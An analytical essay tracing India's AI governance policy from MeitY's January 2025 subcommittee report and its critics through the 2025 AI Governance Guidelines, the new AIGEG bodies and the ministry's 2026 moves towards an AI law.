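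The secretariat would also examine technical measures against deepfakes, such as watermarks, labels and fact-checking tools. NITI Aayog's work, which predates the boom in generative AI, has no clear precedent for these measures. The closest precedent is the labelling clause in MeitY's revised advisory.

Finally, a sub-group would suggest measures for the proposed Digital India Act, including better ways to handle complaints. NITI Aayog had likewise expected in 2021 that legislation might come later. This recommendation could have led to enforceable duties, but it depended on a stalled bill. The Centre for Internet and Society noted that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, had said in January 2025 that the ministry was in no hurry to take the Act forward.

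### The consultation and the critics

MeitY published the report on 6 January 2025 and asked for comments by 27 January, a deadline it later extended to 27 February. The number of responses is unclear. In March, MeitY said it had received over 100 suggestions (Nagar, 2025), but the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) later reported more than 2,500 submissions. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a submission would normally contain at least one suggestion.

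Several critics objected that companies would have to do too little. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) said self-regulation and broad ethical principles were a helpful start but could not guarantee people's rights, and it asked for enforceable legal standards. Sridhar expected companies to do the bare minimum under voluntary commitments, and objected that self-regulation takes decisions about AI away from democratic control. The Centre for Internet and Society was milder. It welcomed transparency commitments but also wanted audits, and it made no general demand for a new AI law in its comments.

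The subcommittee wanted the government to regulate only when harm was real and specific, according to the Independent Directors Databank. It also thought that turning the committee or the secretariat into a statutory body would first require much more analysis, including of unintended results. In its conclusion, quoted in Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the subcommittee made reducing harm the core principle of regulation but added that enabling innovation can itself reduce harm.

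This reasoning depends on good evidence of harm, and the incident database was unlikely to supply enough of it. A state pension office would have to report that its software had wrongly refused thousands of widows, but a private lender whose software wrongly refused the same women would not. The database would therefore contain the least evidence about the private companies whose voluntary commitments it was supposed to test. The Centre for Internet and Society added that even public bodies might fail to recognise faults, because they often buy their AI systems from others and may not understand them well enough. It wanted risk assessments before deployment, since a database records harm only after it has happened, and asked MeitY to open the database to researchers.

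Ravindran kept working on the idea. *AI Incident Reporting*, a CeRAI discussion paper he wrote with Raju in October 2025, still leaves open what an AI incident is and who should be responsible for acknowledging one.

The Internet Governance Project made the opposite objection. It called AI a marketing term for many different kinds of software, and saw no need for a new regime to govern them all. Gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so a person could challenge a discriminatory AI system under existing law. Companies could settle many questions of liability by contract. Regulators might review medical AI as they do prescription drugs, and navigation software as they do other aviation technology. The subcommittee also started from existing law and preferred rules by sector, but it wanted new bodies to coordinate them. The Project accepted one of these, the inter-ministerial committee,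 in principle.

However, the Project did not fully side with industry. It wrote that a generic self-regulatory approach to AI would not work and that high-risk uses might need more state intervention. It also doubted that watermarks and labels could address bias or gaps in accountability.

Businesses were mostly content with the report. USISPF praised its recommendations as neither rigid nor unnecessarily punitive. In Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, the law firm Anagram Partners worried that a focus on harm might stifle innovation. The subcommittee had tried to address this concern by treating innovation as a way to reduce harm. When the final Guidelines came out in November, Nasscom said they put into practice the model that industry had "consistently proposed", according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*.

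Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon warned that industry's role in the new bodies could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies that supervise them. The subcommittee wanted to include outsiders because they had expertise that officials lacked. That is a good reason to consult companies, but it does not protect against their influence. To limit that influence, the Centre for Internet and Society proposed capping the share of industry representatives, fully disclosing experts' affiliations, and giving seats to civil society.

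The Cell for Law and Technology complained that the subcommittee had overlooked the surge in deepfakes during India's elections and had not treated the lack of a specific law on them as a gap. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, suggested a duty to disclose deepfakes, modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The subcommittee held that existing laws could already be used against the people responsible and that technical measures needed study. MeitY went further in its 2026 amendment to the IT Rules.

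## What did the final Guidelines keep, change or drop, and has their approach lasted?

In July 2025, MeitY formed a drafting committee to review the public comments on the January report and write the final text. Ravindran chaired this group too. An annexure to the 2025 Guidelines lists eleven people. Six worked for or advised MeitY, the telecommunications department or the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. Two others, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, were fellows of NITI Aayog. Ghosh had already sat on the subcommittee, as had Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. None of the eleven came from the rights groups that had criticised the January report.

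### Principles from the central bank

The drafting committee took its seven principles, which it called sutras, from a report on AI in finance rather than from the subcommittee's eight principles or NITI Aayog's seven. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, published that report, known as FREE-AI, in August 2025, after the drafting committee had started work. The drafting committee called the RBI's list useful and adapted it to suit every sector and technology, but did not explain why it preferred this list to the subcommittee's. Ravindran had also sat on the RBI's committee, so familiarity may have played a part.

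The three lists overlap a good deal:

| Subject | 2021 Principles | January 2025 report | 2025 sutras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No heading | No heading | Trust is the Foundation |
| Human values and control | Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | Human-centred values and "do no harm" | People First |
| Innovation | No heading | Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Innovation over Restraint |
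| Fairness | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Explanation | Transparency | Transparency | Understandable by Design |
| Safety | Safety and reliability | Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Privacy | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | No heading |
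| Governing through technology | No heading | Digital-by-design governance | No heading, but a techno-legal approach in the recommendations |

The main novelty is the sutra "Innovation over Restraint". The subcommittee had also listed innovation, but the drafting committee ranked it above caution, saying that, all other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read narrowly, this rarely applies, because other things are seldom equal. Its practical effect depends on what regulators do when they lack evidence. For example, a health regulator might not know whether a diagnostic tool misses more tumours in women than in men. It could wait for evidence, or it could let hospitals use the tool until someone shows a problem. The sutra favours the second course, as does the committee's advice that regulators should prioritise "real and present harm"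 and threats to life, livelihood or well-being.

Trust is also a new heading, but it gives developers little to do. The committee argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.

Privacy no longer has its own heading in the 2025 Guidelines. One possible reason is that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, made a general principle less necessary. But the Act was not yet in force when the committee wrote, and the committee listed unsettled questions about it, such as how far developers may train models on publicly available personal data. It also named data protection as an area where the government might amend the law to encourage innovation. Privacy appears elsewhere in the Guidelines, mostly as something that technical tools can protect.

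Redress is also missing from the sutras, although NITI Aayog had included it in three of its principles. The committee moved redress to the recommendations, asking organisations to offer complaint channels in several languages and respond within a reasonable time. It also added environmental responsibility, which was not a heading in either earlier list, and encouraged developers to use smaller models that need fewer resources.

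The committee cited only one NITI Aayog document, a 2020 paper on data sharing, and did not cite the 2018 Strategy or the 2021 Principles. The preface uses the 2018 Strategy's slogan, "AI for All", but the Principal Scientific Adviser credits the vision to the Prime Minister. By contrast, about ten of the 51 reference notes cite writing by the committee's own members or by iSPIRT. Several of these works, including Mohanty's paper on making self-regulation work and iSPIRT's answers to questions about techno-legal regulation, support the committee's main proposals. This does not make the proposals wrong, but it means that part of their support comes from the committee itself.

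### From permission to voluntary measures

In the first advisory of March 2024, MeitY asked companies to get permission before releasing under-tested models. The drafting committee recommended nearly the opposite, advising regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions, etc." unless they deem them necessary. Like the subcommittee, it preferred to regulate the uses of AI sector by sector rather than the underlying technology.

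The committee found that existing laws could address many of the risks, so a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage". An annexure matches seven kinds of harm to statutes. Some of the matches are good, including those for deepfakes, which the subcommittee had already covered.

The four statutes the committee listed for discriminatory hiring software are a weaker match. They concern disabled people, transgender people, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (groups that have historically faced caste discrimination or exclusion). None would be an obvious remedy if a private company's software marked down Muslim applicants. The committee described the list as illustrative, so other laws might apply, but it did not name any.

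The drafting committee did find gaps in existing laws. The law against prenatal sex selection needed review because people could misuse AI that analyses radiology images to learn the sex of a foetus. The Information Technology Act, written in 2000, needed a clearer definition of "intermediary". Like the subcommittee, the drafting committee doubted that the safe harbour covers many AI systems, and wanted an amendment to settle how the law classifies them and who is liable for them.

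The drafting committee favoured a graded system of liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on what it does, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. A firm that adapts a model for medical advice would therefore bear more responsibility than one that uses the same model to sort office email. The RBI's committee had suggested that regulators tolerate first-time or one-off failures in finance. The drafting committee noted this suggestion without adopting it for every sector, and stressed that the rule of law is paramount.

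The final Guidelines kept the incident database from the January report but dropped the proposed requirement that public bodies report to it. The drafting committee wanted only to encourage reports from public and private organisations. Individuals could report too, which might bring in cases that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The Guidelines give two definitions of an incident. The main text uses the OECD's, under which an AI system must have led to a specific harm, while the glossary also includes malfunctions that could cause harm. If a hospital's software recommended a fatal dose and a nurse caught the mistake, that would be an incident under the glossary but not under the main text.

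Because companies can ignore voluntary measures, the committee proposed rewards for adopting them: government certification or endorsement, technical help, access to regulatory sandboxes, and venture capital for responsible firms. It also expected pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings to help enforce the measures. The committee asked companies to publish transparency reports, but let them send sensitive or proprietary information to regulators confidentially, which leaves competitors and civil society with less of the information they need to apply that pressure.

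The half-tested chatbot on a messaging app from the March 2024 example shows the difference in method. Under the 2025 Guidelines, the company could launch it without permission. The company should obey existing law, assess the risk of harm in India, publish the results and give users a way to complain. If the chatbot then invented a criminal record for a candidate, the candidate could sue the company for defamation, but not merely for skipping the risk report. A court would apply the law as it stood, because graded liability was only a recommendation.

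The committee left several ways to make duties binding later:

- Sector regulators could turn some voluntary measures into mandatory ones as the industry matured.
- Sensitive uses, or uses that affect vulnerable groups, might carry extra obligations.
- Existing laws could change in the medium term, and new laws could follow in the long term.
- MeitY might publish a schedule within 9 to 12 months to ensure compliance with its accountability measures.

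The committee gave no test for when the industry would be mature enough, or for when a regulator may deem licensing necessary. A company reading the Guidelines in November 2025 could reasonably have expected several years of voluntary measures.

### The ministry's reply in December 2025

The Internet Freedom Foundation's objection to the January report, that voluntary principles cannot guarantee people's rights, applies equally to the final text. According to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), Jitin Prasada, the minister of state at MeitY, told the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025 that the approach is based on risk and evidence and that sector regulators are still responsible for enforcement.

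The statement's title overstates what the Guidelines can do. They are not binding and cannot forbid anyone to deploy a system, so any restriction has to come from an existing law or a regulator's order. The committee also did not define a high-risk system. It mentioned health and finance as sensitive sectors and recommended that the government develop a framework for classifying risk, a task NITI Aayog had left unfinished in 2021.

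Prasada's statement also conceded much of the critics' case. MeitY acknowledged that the Guidelines created no new statutory system of independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and relied on existing laws instead. This position is coherent if existing regulators have the staff and powers to check AI systems, but the drafting committee wrote that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to manage AI risks or oversee deployment. It recommended training them.

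### New bodies in April 2026

MeitY set up both bodies the committee had proposed. On 13 April 2026 it created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. This was the committee's AI Governance Group, renamed and given a larger task. Five days later, the public broadcaster reported that the government had formed the Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the AIGEG (News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026)).

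The committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, but Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the IT minister, Vaishnaw, as chair and the Adviser as an ordinary member, alongside the chief executive of NITI Aayog. The IT ministry, which promotes the AI industry, therefore also leads the group that oversees it.

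The committee had also suggested seats for the RBI and the regulators of telecoms, competition, data protection and securities, but none of them is a member. Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that their absence had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The criticism is strong because the 2025 Guidelines leave nearly all enforcement to these regulators. The group can still consult them, but they have no vote or regular place in the body meant to coordinate them.

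The extra words in the group's name reflect tasks the committee had not assigned it. The government's Economic Survey had called for an authority to fit the use of AI to labour market conditions. According to Vikaspedia, the group must therefore assess in advance how AI will affect jobs, plan for ten years of deployment, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The "defer" category is in tension with "Innovation over Restraint", since it lets the government recommend waiting when data, skills, laws or workers are not ready.

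Within weeks, Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported on 29 April that unnamed senior officials expected the group to push for something stronger than guidelines, a unified legal framework. It would cover every company that offers AI tools in India, including developers of language models. This would be a real change of method, because duties would apply to the companies that make the technology as well as to its uses in each sector. However, the group had not adopted the plan.

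### Towards a law

On 3 July 2026, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that new rules under existing laws had met the government's first concerns about AI. He then added, "We may need to make a new law," according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Krishnan gave no date for such a law.

Later that month, he said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some of the most advanced models. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes him as wanting safeguards that AI platforms "must follow", without stifling innovation. He expected the design to take time because the law would have to keep pace with the technology.

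Vaishnaw went further on 8 October. He said the time had come to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026), and promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would focus on safety and deepfakes, and also cover skills and people whom AI might leave behind. But he did not abandon the approach of the 2025 Guidelines. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he argued legislation alone could not govern AI, called for a "techno-legal solution", and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks.

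On 23 October, he was more definite about legislation, saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and now called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper now had a vaguer deadline of the "coming weeks". EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he had not said what prompted the change or set out any draft obligations. He did call for human oversight across AI systems and their uses, which the drafting committee had also wanted.

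The reversal came less than a year after MeitY told Parliament, in December 2025, that a general AI law was unnecessary at that stage. The wording of the 2025 Guidelines allows for such a change, because the committee based its finding on "the current assessment of risks". The timing fits the committee's plan less well, since it had left new laws to the long term.

Work under the Guidelines continued in the meantime, with uneven results. On 30 October, the telecom regulator followed the sector-by-sector method by issuing draft guidelines based on the sutras. A day later, MeitY launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). DEPA uses digital consent tokens to control who may use a person's data, and was the drafting committee's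 example of a techno-legal approach. The committee had warned that the privacy tools could make a model perform worse, and that DEPA could do little about what a model does after training.

Work on copyright was behind schedule. The drafting committee had left most of that question to a separate government committee, but suggested that it allow developers to mine text and data, with some protection for copyright holders. The copyright committee finished its first working paper in December 2025 and was supposed to finish a second by February 2026. The second paper had still not appeared in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

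The consultation paper on AI regulation is late too. On 6 December, four weeks after Vaishnaw's first deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to these developments, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. New capabilities are a good reason to revise a draft, but they will keep arriving, so MeitY could give the same reason again in the spring. Until the paper is published, companies cannot tell whether the law would require approval before release, as the first advisory did, or make some of the voluntary measures mandatory.
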